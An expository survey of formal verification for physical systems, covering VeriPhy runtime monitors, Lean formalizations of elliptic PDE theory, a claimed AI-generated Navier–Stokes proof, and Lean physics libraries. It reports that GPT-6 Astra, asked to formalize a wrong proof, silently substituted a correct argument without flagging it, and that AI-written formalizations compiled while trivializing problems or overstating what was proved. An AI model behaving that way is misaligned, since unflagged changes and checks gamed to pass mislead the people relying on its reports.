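The car theorem applies to a program with real numbers and a nondeterministic choice, which no chip can run. VeriPhy, which Brandon Bohrer and colleagues presented in 2018, turns a KeYmaera X model into machine code, with proofs along the way. It derives two monitors from the model that run alongside the real controller. One checks each proposed action. In the car example, it would reject acceleration unless *room* held, and a fallback would brake instead. The other compares successive sensor readings with the differential equations to see whether the world still behaves like the model.

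The checks must then run on machine numbers. VeriPhy replaces each real number with a pair of bounds and rounds them outwards, so a test passes only if it is certainly true. A verified compiler, CakeML, produces the machine code. The controller that proposes actions can be any unverified software. Bohrer and colleagues tried the system on a small ground robot.

The guarantee holds only while the second monitor's conditions are met. On the wet road, the monitor would detect that the car was slowing too little and trigger the fallback, but the car would already be braking as hard as it could. The guarantee also assumes accurate sensors, since the monitors can only be as accurate as the sensor readings. Because the chain passes through several provers, its users also have to trust the translations between them.

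### A special-purpose logic or a general library

KeYmaera X is the better tool for the car because the program is one line, the invariant is a polynomial, and a decision procedure does the algebra. Platzer's group and others have used its logic to verify train control and an airborne collision-avoidance system, and no Lean project has published anything comparable.

The convenience comes from restricting what one can express. A state is a finite list of real numbers, so it can't fully represent the temperature of an unevenly heated tank, which is a function of position. The basic logic has no probabilities. Its decision procedure handles polynomials, but the reactor equations contain $e^{-M/T}$. One can replace $e^{-M/T}$ with a variable $w$ that satisfies $w'=w\,\frac{M}{T^2}\,T'$, but one then has to prove any other facts needed about $w$. The procedure's worst-case running time grows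 doubly exponentially with the number of variables, which makes systems with dozens of them difficult.

Doll and Shames object that KeYmaera X passes arithmetic to outside programs such as Mathematica, where a bug could let a false theorem through. In Lean, the kernel checks everything. They also argue that because all of Mathlib uses the same definitions, one proof can combine a stability theorem with a theorem about random processes, whereas Rocq users have to choose among competing libraries even for the real numbers. However, Lean users have to model the control loop by hand, and Mathlib's tactics for nonlinear inequalities are weaker than a full decision procedure.

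Several projects try to combine the two by defining the logic inside a general proof assistant. In 2017, Bohrer and others proved in both Isabelle and Rocq that the rules of differential dynamic logic are sound. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (2026) cites Enes and Prebet's dLean, which formalizes the logic in Lean. *Repeated Binary Direct Collinear Impacts Under Incremental Contact Laws With Residual Indentation* (2026) cites IsaVODEs, which supports the verification of hybrid systems in Isabelle, and SHSLib, which formalizes stochastic hybrid systems on top of Mathlib. SHSLib is the closest in subject to the reactor, which is a stochastic hybrid system, but the library dates only from 2026.

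## How far are partial differential equations formalized?

At the end of 2025, Lean had almost no theorems about solutions of partial differential equations, such as the heat equation, which governs how temperature changes in an unevenly heated tank. Two downstream libraries from 2026 now cover much of the theory of linear equations for systems in equilibrium, where nothing changes with time, but neither is reported to include a theorem about the heat equation. A much-publicized Lean proof from September 2026 concerns the equations of fluid flow, but later accounts mention no independent check.

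### Weak derivatives and weak solutions

Let $u$ be the temperature at each point of a body and $a$ the conductivity of the material there. Heat flows from hot to cold at the rate $-a\nabla u$. In equilibrium, the heat leaving any small region equals the heat $f$ that a reaction releases inside it, so

$$-\nabla\cdot(a\nabla u)=f.$$

Balancing momentum in the same way gives the equations of fluid flow, and balancing the forces inside a solid gives the equations of elasticity, which an engineer needs to show that the wall of a pressurized tank will hold.

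A one-metre rod is held at 0 degrees at its left end and 90 degrees at its right. The left half has conductivity 2 and the right half has conductivity 1. At steady state the same heat flows through both halves, so the temperature rises by 60 degrees per metre on the left and 120 on the right. The temperature graph has a corner at the joint, so the temperature has no derivative there. The heat equation contains second derivatives, so if it is read literally, it has no solution for this rod.

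The way out uses integration by parts. Let φ be a test function, meaning a smooth function that is zero near the ends. For a smooth $u$, the integral of $u\varphi'$ equals minus the integral of $u'\varphi$. For the rod, let $g$ be 60 on the left half and 120 on the right. Integrating each half separately gives

$$\int_0^1 u\varphi'\,dx=30\,\varphi(\tfrac12)-\int_0^{1/2}60\,\varphi\,dx-30\,\varphi(\tfrac12)-\int_{1/2}^1 120\,\varphi\,dx=-\int_0^1 g\varphi\,dx.$$

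The terms at the joint cancel because the temperature is 30 degrees on both sides. So $g$ behaves like a derivative of $u$ in every such integral, even though $u$ has a corner at the joint, and mathematicians call $g$ the weak derivative of $u$. If the temperature jumped from 30 to 50 at the joint, a term $-20\,\varphi(\tfrac12)$ would remain. No function $g$ could reproduce that term, so $u$ would have no weak derivative.

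Armstrong and Kempe (2026), in *Formalization of De Giorgi-Nash-Moser Theory in Lean*, define the same thing on an open region Ω in several dimensions. A function $g$ is the weak partial derivative of $u$ in direction $i$ if

$$\int_\Omega u\,\partial_i\varphi\,dx=-\int_\Omega g\,\varphi\,dx\quad\text{for every test function }\varphi.$$

The space $L^p(\Omega)$ contains the functions for which $\int|u|^p$ is finite. The Sobolev space $W^{1,p}(\Omega)$ contains the functions in $L^p$ whose weak partial derivatives are also in $L^p$. The limits of test functions in $W^{1,2}$ form a smaller space, $W^{1,2}_0$, whose members are zero on the boundary in a generalized sense.

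To get a weak solution, multiply the equation by a test function, integrate, and move one derivative onto φ:

$$\int_\Omega a\nabla u\cdot\nabla\varphi\,dx=\int_\Omega f\varphi\,dx.$$

A function $u$ in $W^{1,2}$ that satisfies this for every φ is a weak solution. The rod's temperature is a weak solution because the rod has no heat source, $au'$ is 120 everywhere, and $\int 120\,\varphi'=0$.

Sobolev spaces suit this purpose because they are complete, meaning that if a sequence of approximations gets closer and closer together, its limit is in the space. Continuously differentiable functions lack this property, since smooth curves can converge to one with a corner. Existence proofs need completeness because they usually find the solution as a limit.

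### What proof assistants had by 2025

Armstrong and Kempe trace the earlier work. In 2017 Boldo, Clément, Faissole, Martin and Mayero proved the Lax–Milgram theorem in Rocq. It gives existence and uniqueness for weak problems in general but doesn't mention any particular space of functions. In 2024 van Doorn and Macbeth formalized the Gagliardo–Nirenberg–Sobolev inequality in Lean. In three dimensions, one case of it bounds the sixth-power size of a function by the size of its gradient,

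$$\Big(\int|u|^6\Big)^{1/6}\le C\Big(\int|\nabla u|^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

which limits how tall a spike can be for a given gradient.

In 2025 Moritz Doll formalized Schwartz functions, which are smooth and decay very quickly at infinity, and tempered distributions, which are generalized functions that can represent a point source of heat. He also built Sobolev spaces from the Fourier transform, which turns differentiation into multiplication by frequency. His paper ended by noting that "non-trivial results about solutions of partial differential equations" could not yet be proved in Lean. One obstacle was that his spaces, which are now in Mathlib, describe functions on all of $\mathbb R^n$, while a physical system such as a tank occupies a region with boundaries.

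Armstrong and Kempe's paper appeared about six months later, in April 2026. Their work, like the second library, relied heavily on language models.

### An existence proof

*Formalising Linear Elliptic PDE Theory in Lean 4* (Soto Franco and Marshall-Stevens, 2026) formalizes the Dirichlet problem, which for heat means finding the temperature inside a region given the heat sources and the temperature on the boundary. The paper sets the boundary temperature to zero. If the whole boundary has the same temperature, this is only a choice of scale. Elliptic here roughly means that heat flows down every temperature gradient, at a rate with positive lower and upper bounds. The equation can also include a fluid that carries heat.

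In the simplest case, $a=1$ and $B[u,v]=\int\nabla u\cdot\nabla v$. The task is to find $u$ in $W^{1,2}_0$ with $B[u,v]=\int fv$ for every $v$ in the same space. The norm on this space is given by $\|u\|^2=\int u^2+\int|\nabla u|^2$. Solving this depends on coercivity, which means that $B[u,u]\ge\beta\|u\|^2$ for some fixed $\beta>0$ and all $u$ in the space.

1. In one dimension, suppose $u(0)=0$ on an interval of length $L$. Then $u(x)$ is the integral of $u'$ from 0 to $x$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $u(x)^2\le x\int u'^2$. Integrating over $x$ gives $\int u^2\le\frac{L^2}{2}\int u'^2$.
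2. Enclose the region in a cube of side $L$ and apply step 1 along every line parallel to an axis. Averaging over the $n$ directions gives the Poincaré inequality, $\int u^2\le\frac{L^2}{2n}\int|\nabla u|^2$, first for test functions and then for their limits.
3. Therefore $\|u\|^2\le\big(1+\frac{L^2}{2n}\big)B[u,u]$, and $B$ is coercive. For a tank that fits in a two-metre cube, $\frac{L^2}{2n}=\frac23$ and β = 0.6.
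4. For a fixed $u$, $B[u,v]$ is linear and bounded in $v$. By the Riesz representation theorem some function $Au$ satisfies $\langle Au,v\rangle=B[u,v]$ for all $v$.
5. Coercivity gives $\beta\|u\|^2\le\langle Au,u\rangle\le\|Au\|\,\|u\|$, so $\|Au\|\ge\beta\|u\|$. Hence $A$ never sends two functions to the same place, and its outputs form a closed subspace.
6. If $w$ is perpendicular to every output, then $0=\langle Aw,w\rangle\ge\beta\|w\|^2$, so $w=0$. The outputs fill the whole space.
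7. The Riesz theorem also turns the right-hand side into $\langle g,v\rangle$ for some $g$. The one function $u$ with $Au=g$ is the weak solution, and $\|u\|\le\|g\|/\beta$.

Steps 4 to 7 are the Lax–Milgram theorem, which is in Mathlib. Soto Franco and Marshall-Stevens supplied steps 1 to 3 and the space itself. They then proved that if the coefficients and sources are smooth enough, the weak solution is smooth inside the region and satisfies the original equation there.

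One mistake in their smoothness estimates got past the kernel. The estimates bound the second derivatives of $u$ by a constant $C$ times the size of $f$ and $u$. In Lean the order of the quantifiers was at first

```lean
∀ f u, ∃ C, ...   -- C may depend on the solution
∃ C, ∀ f u, ...   -- one C for all solutions
```

with the first line where the second belonged. If $C$ can depend on $u$, one can always pick it large enough, and the inequality restricts nothing. The wrong version built without complaint and used only the standard axioms. The authors found it when they compared the Lean statements with the textbook.

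### A steady state that no tank would reach

If the reaction gives off more heat where it is hotter, the source becomes $f+su$ with $s>0$, and $B[u,u]$ becomes $\int|\nabla u|^2-s\int u^2$. By the Poincaré inequality in step 2, this stays coercive as long as $s$ is below $2n/L^2$, or 1.5 per square metre for the two-metre cube. The exact limit for a tank that fills the cube is larger. It is the smallest possible ratio of $\int|\nabla u|^2$ to $\int u^2$, which is $3\pi^2/4\approx7.4$. The library has a proof that some function attains this ratio, but its explicit constant gives only 1.5.

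Soto Franco and Marshall-Stevens also cover the case without coercivity. They prove that the equation has exactly one weak solution for every $f$ unless $s$ belongs to a certain countable set, which has finitely many members below any bound. For the cube, $s=10$ isn't in that set, so there is a unique steady temperature. But this solution is useless for predicting how a real tank behaves. If the cube is heated evenly, the solution makes the centre colder than the walls, whereas a real tank with $s=10$ would get hotter and hotter, because the reaction would release heat faster than conduction could carry it away. One has to study the time-dependent equation to find that out.

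The library's maximum principles are more directly useful. In their simplest form, they imply that a region with no heat source is never hotter inside than at the hottest point of its boundary.

### Continuity where the material changes

The reactor's specification limits the temperature at every point, but a weak solution is determined only up to a set of volume zero, so "the temperature at the sensor" has no meaning until someone proves that the solution has a continuous version. Earlier proofs required the conductivity to vary continuously in a controlled way, but the conductivity of a tank jumps where the mixture meets the steel. De Giorgi in 1957 and Nash in 1958 independently showed that upper and lower bounds on the conductivity are enough, which settled Hilbert's nineteenth problem.

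Armstrong and Kempe formalized it for a ball in three or more dimensions. If the conductivity is at least 1 and at most Λ, the solution has a continuous version $v$ on the ball of half the radius, with

$$|v(x)-v(y)|\le K|x-y|^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha\ge e^{-C\sqrt\Lambda}.$$

Their proof starts by bounding the solution from above. One takes a series of shrinking balls and rising temperature levels, and measures by $Y_n$ how much of the solution exceeds the $n$th level on the $n$th ball. These amounts satisfy

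$$Y_{n+1}\le C\,b^n\,Y_n^{1+\delta}$$

for constants $C$, $b$ and $\delta>0$. Because of the power above 1, small values shrink faster than $b^n$ can enlarge them. With $C=1$, $b=2$ and δ = 1, a start of 0.1 gives at most 0.01, then 0.0002, then 0.00000016. A start of 1 gives 1, 2 and 16, and the bound is worthless. One therefore chooses the levels high enough to make the start small, and concludes that the temperature exceeds the final level nowhere on the smallest ball, apart from a set of volume zero.

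Armstrong and Kempe's Lean proof uses the positive part of a solution minus a level, a function that takes one line to write down in a textbook. They first had to prove that this function belongs to the Sobolev space, which required a chain rule for weak derivatives.

They gave explicit formulas for every constant, which are rare in textbooks, but the resulting bounds may still be loose. Stainless steel conducts heat about 25 times as well as water, so $\sqrt\Lambda=5$. Another of their theorems, Harnack's inequality, bounds the ratio between the largest and smallest values of a positive solution on the half-size ball by $e^{C\sqrt\Lambda}$. If $C$ were only 3, this bound would be about 3.3 million. Their theorems also require $f=0$, so they apply inside the wall but not in a mixture that is releasing heat.

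### Two libraries for one space

Armstrong and Kempe's Sobolev library has about 20,000 lines, and they believe it is the first in any proof assistant to define Sobolev spaces on bounded regions through weak derivatives. In Mathlib, an element of $L^p$ is a class of functions that are equal outside a set of measure zero. Whenever a proof moves between a function and its class, Lean searches for the facts that make the expression meaningful, for instance that the values can be added and have a size. For Armstrong and Kempe's types, these searches could exceed Lean's built-in limits, so they worked with ordinary functions, used the $L^p$ size directly, and re-proved the convergence theorems they needed. They also store each function with one chosen weak gradient, because later steps must refer to the same gradient.

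Soto Franco and Marshall-Stevens instead represent a function and its $n$ weak partial derivatives as $n+1$ elements of Mathlib's $L^2$, which are classes of functions equal almost everywhere. Mathlib already has a proof that $L^2$ is a Hilbert space (a complete space with an inner product), so the Riesz and Lax–Milgram theorems apply directly. Smoothness concerns values at points, so to treat it they needed a second definition for ordinary functions and a theorem connecting the two definitions. Existence is easier to prove with classes and continuity with functions, so each group chose the representation that suited its theorem.

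A proof about the steel wall would want both theorems. Armstrong and Kempe assume that a weak solution is given, and Soto Franco and Marshall-Stevens can provide one. To join them, someone would have to:

- move one library to the other's versions of Lean and Mathlib, since Armstrong and Kempe used Lean 4.29 and Soto Franco and Marshall-Stevens used 4.31;
- turn an element of one Sobolev space into a function with a chosen gradient in the other, and show that the two meanings of "weak solution" agree;
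- rescale the theorem from the unit ball to small balls inside the wall.

The conventions differ as well. In a material that conducts differently in different directions, $a$ is a matrix. The two papers put its indices in opposite orders, so the same matrix describes different equations unless it is symmetric. Their upper bounds Λ also differ for such matrices. For

$$a=\begin{pmatrix}1&-3\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

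the definition in Soto Franco and Marshall-Stevens's paper allows Λ = 1, and Armstrong and Kempe's requires 10. Neither difference matters for steel, where $a$ is a single number at each point, but someone who overlooked them could misstate a theorem about another material.

All this work is routine and would be unnecessary if Mathlib had one definition for bounded regions. So far Soto Franco and Marshall-Stevens have prepared only two one-dimensional lemmas for submission.

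### Boundaries, heat and waves

A coolant jacket removes heat at a rate that depends on the wall's temperature, so a realistic model needs the heat flow at the boundary. That requires integration by parts with a boundary term, which Mathlib doesn't have for general regions. According to Soto Franco and Marshall-Stevens, the closest substitute is a 2026 library that Chow, Liao and Qin wrote for a theorem in geometry. It proves a divergence theorem on curved spaces with a boundary, but it assumes that the boundary term equals an integral over the surface.

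The heat equation is parabolic, which roughly means that its solutions become smoother over time. Pressure waves and vibrations obey hyperbolic equations, which carry a disturbance at a finite speed. Neither elliptic library is reported to include a result of either kind, though they have some of the ingredients. A standard way to solve the heat equation is to write the starting temperature as a sum of eigenfunctions, which keep their shape as they fade. The $k$th eigenfunction fades like $e^{-\lambda_k t}$. Soto Franco and Marshall-Stevens construct any finite number of eigenfunctions, but they haven't assembled them into one infinite basis or proved that $\lambda_k$ grows without limit.

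Both libraries cover equations with a single unknown function. Elasticity has three, one for each direction in which a point can move. De Giorgi later showed that his continuity theorem can fail for systems with more than one unknown function.

| Material | Coverage status |
|---|---|
| Lax–Milgram theorem | in Mathlib, and in Rocq |
| Sobolev spaces on all of $\mathbb R^n$ | in Mathlib |
| Sobolev spaces on bounded regions | two separate downstream libraries |
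| Linear elliptic equations, inside the region | downstream |
| Linear elliptic equations, up to the boundary | first steps downstream |
| Heat and wave equations, elasticity | not in either elliptic library |
| Fluid equations | downstream, with no independent check reported |

### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid of constant density:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+(u\cdot\nabla)u=\nu\Delta u-\nabla p+f,\qquad \nabla\cdot u=0.$$

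Here $u$ is the velocity, $p$ the pressure, ν the viscosity and $f$ an outside force. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that weak solutions exist. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question of whether smooth solutions always exist one of its million-dollar problems. The institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements, and Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* states all four in Lean. A and B are that smooth solutions always exist, in unlimited space and in a periodic box respectively, and C and D are that they sometimes don't.

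OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) announced a proof of statements C and D by an unreleased model. In the proof, a fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and its speed becomes infinite in finite time while its energy stays finite. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, then formalized and verified the proof in Lean in 17 hours, and the code is public.

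The existing Lean proof concerns smooth solutions, so the result can be stated with ordinary derivatives and no Sobolev spaces, but the proof is less elementary. One flow that breaks down isn't enough to prove statement C, because another smooth flow with the same initial state and the same force might not break down. The written proof rules this out with a uniqueness lemma showing that the difference between two such solutions is zero, and the Lean version of that lemma uses a Sobolev inequality.

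Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* notes that the result has no immediate practical consequences, since real fluids consist of molecules. It would matter for a formal safety proof, though. If the result is right, no general theorem can guarantee that a smooth flow stays smooth, so a proof about a stirred tank must either show that the flow in that tank does, or use weak solutions and prove the temperature bound for every one of them.

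The Lean proof is not a translation of the written one. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two in detail at two places. In the first, both proofs solve an equation by dividing each frequency component of a function $F$ by a number that can be very small. To control $m$ derivatives of the solution, the written proof needs $m+4$ derivatives of $F$ and the Lean proof needs $m+5$, so the Lean estimate is weaker. The second is a bound on the pressure in the uniqueness lemma. The written proof cites a known theorem about an operator on $L^{3/2}$, while the Lean proof uses the much easier $L^2$ version with a Sobolev inequality and gets a different bound.

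Despite these discrepancies, Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they take no position on whether the written proof is correct. They object to treating the code as a check of the paper. To show why, they gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative for $x\ge-1$, based on the wrong factorization $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, and asked it to formalize the proof in Lean. The model returned a valid proof that used the correct factorization, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, without flagging the change. An AI system that only has to produce code that Lean accepts need not preserve the original argument or its errors.

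Hours before OpenAI's result appeared, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a competing one. It showed that solutions of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Buckmaster said that Lean had verified the three results they published. They held back a fourth, on Navier–Stokes equations with weakened viscosity, because its Lean check hadn't finished.

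Outsiders still need to replay the proof of OpenAI's theorem with tools they trust and read the definitions behind its final statement. A copy of the repository's introductory file on codekk refers to instructions for Comparator, a tool that checks a Lean proof against a separately written statement. Quanta Magazine wrote that the result still had to hold up to further scrutiny, and Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* said that independent mathematicians had yet to examine the claim. Quanta, Mint, and Bastounis and colleagues do not report that anyone outside OpenAI has completed both checks, so the theorem is best treated as unverified. Outsiders can also compare the theorem with Google DeepMind's version of statement C, which OpenAI did not write. A Lean proof that OpenAI's theorem implies this version would show that the two groups had read the Clay problem the same way.

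## Can the laws of physics be stated in a proof assistant?

The laws of physics can be stated in a proof assistant, usually in a few lines. But nobody can prove a law of physics from mathematics alone, so someone has to assume it, and the way it is assumed determines how far a mistake can spread. Several groups have built physics libraries in Lean since 2022, and these are strongest in particle physics, quantum theory and textbook mechanics. They contain very little about the physics of steel, valves and real fluids, which a proof about the reactor would also need.

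### Axioms, hypotheses and structures

The ideal gas law, $PV=nRT$, relates the pressure $P$, volume $V$, amount $n$ and temperature $T$ of a gas through a constant $R$. Because it is a claim about real gases, experiments can show that it is false, and they do at high pressure. A mathematical definition, by contrast, can't be false, because it only fixes the meaning of a word.

The quickest way to put the law into Lean is to declare it as an axiom. Here is a careless attempt:

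```lean
axiom R : ℝ
axiom gas_law : ∀ P V n T : ℝ, P * V = n * R * T

theorem anything (Q : Prop) : Q := by
  have h := gas_law 1 1 0 0
  norm_num at h
```

The axiom `gas_law` is meant to relate the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of one gas, but it applies to any four numbers. With pressure 1, volume 1, no gas and temperature 0, it gives 1 = 0. Everything follows from a contradiction, so `anything` proves every statement `Q`, including "the tank never overheats" and "the tank overheats". The kernel accepts these proofs. `#print axioms` would list `gas_law`, but a reader would still have to notice what is wrong with it.

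More careful axioms can still contradict each other, because physicists routinely use incompatible approximations. Suppose a library has one axiom stating that every gas obeys the ideal gas law and another stating that carbon dioxide obeys the van der Waals equation, which accounts for the size of molecules and the attraction between them. For one mole of carbon dioxide in one litre at 300 K, the first axiom gives a pressure of 24.9 bar and the second gives 22.4 bar. Each axiom is reasonable, but together they allow any statement to be proved, which makes every theorem in the library worthless.

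A hypothesis is safer than an axiom. If the careless gas law is a condition of one theorem, that theorem is vacuous, but other theorems are unaffected. Anyone who wants to use the vacuous one must first prove its condition, which is impossible.

Repeating the same hypotheses in every theorem is tedious, so most projects collect them in a structure, which bundles some data with the conditions that the data must satisfy. This version simplifies one by Bobbin, Sharlin and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing Chemical Physics using the Lean Theorem Prover*:

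```lean
structure IdealGas (R : ℝ) (State : Type) where
  P : State → ℝ
  V : State → ℝ
  n : State → ℝ
  T : State → ℝ
  law : ∀ s, P s * V s = n s * R * T s

theorem boyle {R : ℝ} {State : Type} (g : IdealGas R State)
    (hT : ∀ s s', g.T s = g.T s') (hn : ∀ s s', g.n s = g.n s') :
    ∀ s s', g.P s * g.V s = g.P s' * g.V s' := by
  intro s s'
  rw [g.law, g.law, hT s s', hn s s']
```

An `IdealGas` consists of four functions of the gas's state (pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas) and a proof that they obey the ideal gas law. Boyle's law, that pressure times volume stays constant if the temperature and the amount of gas do, is then a theorem about `IdealGas`. The same library could define a `VanDerWaalsGas` without contradiction, because neither definition implies that all gases satisfy it. If nothing satisfied a structure's conditions, every theorem about it would be vacuously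 true, but constructing one example rules this out.

Using a structure doesn't guarantee that a formal statement matches the physics. In the version by Bobbin and colleagues, $R$ is one of the structure's fields, so two gases can have different gas constants. This doesn't matter for Boyle's law, but it would for a theorem about mixing two gases. They also define `adiabatic` to mean that the energy stays constant. Engineers use the word for a process without heat exchange, in which the energy can still change, as it does when a gas is compressed in an insulated cylinder.

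Physicists also use the word "axiom" for conditions that a theory should satisfy, and these need not be Lean axioms. In a 2026 project, Douglas and others constructed a simple quantum field in Lean and proved that it satisfies the Glimm–Jaffe axioms.

### Units

Engineers check formulas by their dimensions. A length plus a time is meaningless, so a formula that adds them must be wrong. Lean can do this check if each quantity's type records its dimensions. With only length and time, the idea looks like this:

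```lean
-- a real number tagged with its powers of length and time
structure Quantity (L T : ℤ) where
  val : ℝ

def sub {L T : ℤ} (x y : Quantity L T) : Quantity L T :=
  ⟨x.val - y.val⟩

def mul {L T L' T' : ℤ} (x : Quantity L T) (y : Quantity L' T') :
    Quantity (L + L') (T + T') :=
  ⟨x.val * y.val⟩
```

A distance has type `Quantity 1 0`, a speed `Quantity 1 (-1)` and a deceleration `Quantity 1 (-2)`. Subtraction requires both quantities to have the same type, and multiplication adds their powers.

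The braking car's safety condition is $2b(m-x)-v^2\ge0$, where $m-x$ is the gap, $b$ the deceleration and $v$ the speed. Both $2b(m-x)$ and $v^2$ have type `Quantity 2 (-2)`, so Lean accepts the subtraction. If someone forgets the square, Lean reports a type mismatch, because $v$ has type `Quantity 1 (-1)`. With plain real numbers, Lean would accept the incorrect formula. At 20 m/s with $b=5$ m/s², a gap of 2 m would then count as safe, when the car needs 40 m. The proof that the car never crashes would fail, and someone would find the mistake. But if the mistake were in a definition called `safeGap`, and the theorem were only that the car always keeps a safe gap, the proof could still succeed.

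Checking dimensions doesn't catch a wrong factor of 2 or a Celsius reading labelled as kelvin. In the reactor, the reaction rate contains $e^{-M/T}$. With $M=8750$ K and a true temperature of 350 K, the exponent is −25. If the program uses the Celsius value, 77, which also has the type of a temperature, the exponent is about −114, and the computed reaction is more than $10^{38}$ times too slow.

Typed quantities also make algebra harder. The products $xy$ and $yx$ have types with powers $L+L'$ and $L'+L$. Lean doesn't treat these types as the same when $L$ and $L'$ are unknown, so even the statement $xy=yx$ needs a conversion. Marion ran into the same kind of problem with products of state spaces.

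*Lean4Physics* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends a unit system by the mathematician Terence Tao that works this way. It includes the seven base quantities of the international system, derivatives of quantities with units, and conversions between equal dimensions, with a proof that converting is harmless. *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion* (2026) covers conversion between units. A language model wrote much of its Lean code. According to the paper's acknowledgments, reviews repeatedly found gaps between what the text claimed and what the proofs established, and the model then strengthened the proofs.

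### Two libraries with nearly the same name

Li and colleagues call their library PhysLib. It is unrelated to Physlib, the larger community library.

PhysLib divides physics into mechanics, waves, thermodynamics, electromagnetism, optics and modern physics, but in 2025 only mechanics was worked out in detail. The library came with a benchmark of 200 theorem statements for AI systems to prove, 104 from university textbooks and 96 from competition material. In one problem, an object's position after time $t$ is $3t^2-2t$, in metres and seconds, and the task is to prove that its acceleration is 6 m/s² and its starting velocity is −2 m/s. The formula for motion at constant acceleration, $\tfrac12at^2+v_0t$, is given as a hypothesis, so the proof only has to compare the coefficients of two polynomials and needs no calculus.

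The best system tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, proved 39.5% of the statements with PhysLib and 7.5% without it. No general-purpose commercial model proved any of the 34 hardest. Newer models would probably do much better. The library's effect is more interesting, because a model without the right definitions has to rebuild them inside each proof.

Joseph Tooby-Smith started Physlib in 2024 as HepLean, a library for high-energy physics. It later became PhysLean, and took its present name when it merged with a library on quantum information. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026) describes it as covering basic electromagnetism and parts of string theory, quantum field theory and quantum information. Contributions to a separate section, PhyslibAlpha, receive a lighter review.

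Contributors to Physlib choose a starting point, such as a formula for the energy of a system, and prove what follows from it, rather than deriving all of physics from one set of axioms. Someone can later derive that starting point from a deeper theory, and the existing theorems will apply to the deeper theory too. The same approach would suit the reactor. A proof could start from the two equations for concentration and temperature, and a chemist could later derive them from conservation of mass and energy.

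Physlib has fewer people and less money than Mathlib. Krippendorf and colleagues note that Mathlib now has paid reviewers to help with its backlog and Physlib does not. They also report that Mathlib had 137,019 definitions and 289,120 theorems on 24 September 2026, which is more recent than the figures quoted earlier.

### Index notation

Physicists write vectors and their generalizations, tensors, with indices above or below a letter, and a repeated index means a sum. In relativity it matters whether an index is upper or lower. An event at time 5 and distance 3, in units where light has speed 1, has upper components (5, 3) and lower components (5, −3). Multiplying upper by lower components and adding gives 25 − 9 = 16. An observer moving at 0.6 times the speed of light puts the same event at time 4 and distance 0, which also gives 16. Multiplying the upper components by themselves and adding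 gives 34 for the first observer and 16 for the second, so that sum has no physical meaning.

*Formalization of physics index notation in Lean 4* (Tooby-Smith, 2024) gives each index a label, called a color, and each color a dual. Two indices can be summed over only if their colors are dual, so summing over two upper indices is a type error, much like adding a length to a time. A Lean user can now write a standard identity about the Pauli matrices, which describe the spin of an electron, almost as it appears in a textbook.

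Lean converts such a formula first into a tree of operations and then into the tensor itself. The second step is formally verified, but the first follows informal rules, so a reader has to trust that the notation means what it appears to mean.

In November 2024 the notation worked only for complex Lorentz tensors, which particle physicists need. The framework also allows for ordinary vectors and matrices, which engineers use to describe stress in a steel wall, but Tooby-Smith had not yet implemented them.

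### Chemistry and AI-written physics

Work in other proof assistants has covered optical systems, elements of special relativity and parts of Newton's *Principia*. Bobbin and colleagues formalized results from chemistry and physics in Lean 3, an older version of Lean. They derived the Langmuir and BET equations, two standard formulas for how much gas sticks to a surface, along with three gas laws and the equations of motion at constant acceleration.

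The Langmuir formula comes from balancing two rates. Molecules stick at a rate $k_{ad}\,p\,S$, where $p$ is the pressure and $S$ the number of free sites, and leave at a rate $k_d A$, where $A$ is the number of occupied sites. Setting the rates equal gives the occupied fraction

$$\theta=\frac{Kp}{1+Kp},\qquad K=\frac{k_{ad}}{k_d}.$$

The Lean version had to state which quantities must not be zero, which the usual derivation leaves out. The submitted manuscript had a typing error in one of these equations that the Lean version could not have contained, and no one who wrote or refereed the manuscript noticed it until a reader of the preprint pointed it out.

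The BET formula was harder to formalize. The 1938 paper argues that a certain constant equals the reciprocal of the saturation pressure, but Bobbin and colleagues had trouble turning that argument into a proof. They showed instead that the formula goes to infinity as the pressure approaches the reciprocal of the constant, and then assumed the equality as a premise. They also entered the theory's constants and their positivity as global axioms, which is harmless because positive numbers exist, though a structure would have been tidier.

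When they turned to motion, they first tried to state that a quantity is constant by setting its derivative to zero. But Lean assigns a derivative of 0 wherever a function has no derivative, so a temperature that jumps by 100 degrees at noon and is otherwise steady has derivative 0 at all times. They fixed this by requiring the functions to be differentiable.

*Benchmarking Energy Calculations Using Formal Proofs* (2025) computes the energy between molecules in Lean and compares the results with reference values from NIST, the US standards institute. *Towards a Formalised Framework for Analog Electronics and Circuit Theory* (2026) begins to formalize circuit theory. It cites a 2025 Lean formalization of isothermal chemical reactors, which assumes constant temperature and so can't describe overheating.

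In *FormalScience*, Meadows, Zhang and Freitas (2026) tested how cheaply AI systems can produce formal physics. One physicist, working with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, turned 200 university problems, mostly in quantum mechanics and electromagnetism, into Lean statements with complete proofs. The work took a month and cost about 50 US dollars, not counting the physicist's time.

All 200 proofs compile because the procedure kept revising each one until it did. But another language model rated only about 72% of the statements as preserving the logic of the original problem, the lowest score among the seven collections that Meadows and colleagues compared. The 72% is a rough figure because a second, smaller model generally gave stricter scores.

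In one failure, the problem asked for the energy of an electric charge brought in from infinity, which requires an integral of the force along its path. The form of the answer was an assumption in the formal version, and Lean verified only that $x-0=x$. In more than three quarters of the quantum problems, the formal version replaced specialized objects with simpler ones. One replaced a quantum state, which is a vector in an infinite-dimensional space, with a single complex number, and Lean verified that a number times its conjugate is the square of its absolute value.

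Meadows and colleagues blame Mathlib's lack of direct support for vector calculus and quantum mechanical notation. About a quarter of the formal versions also improved on the originals by stating assumptions that the textbook had left unstated.

### An error in a paper on the Higgs field

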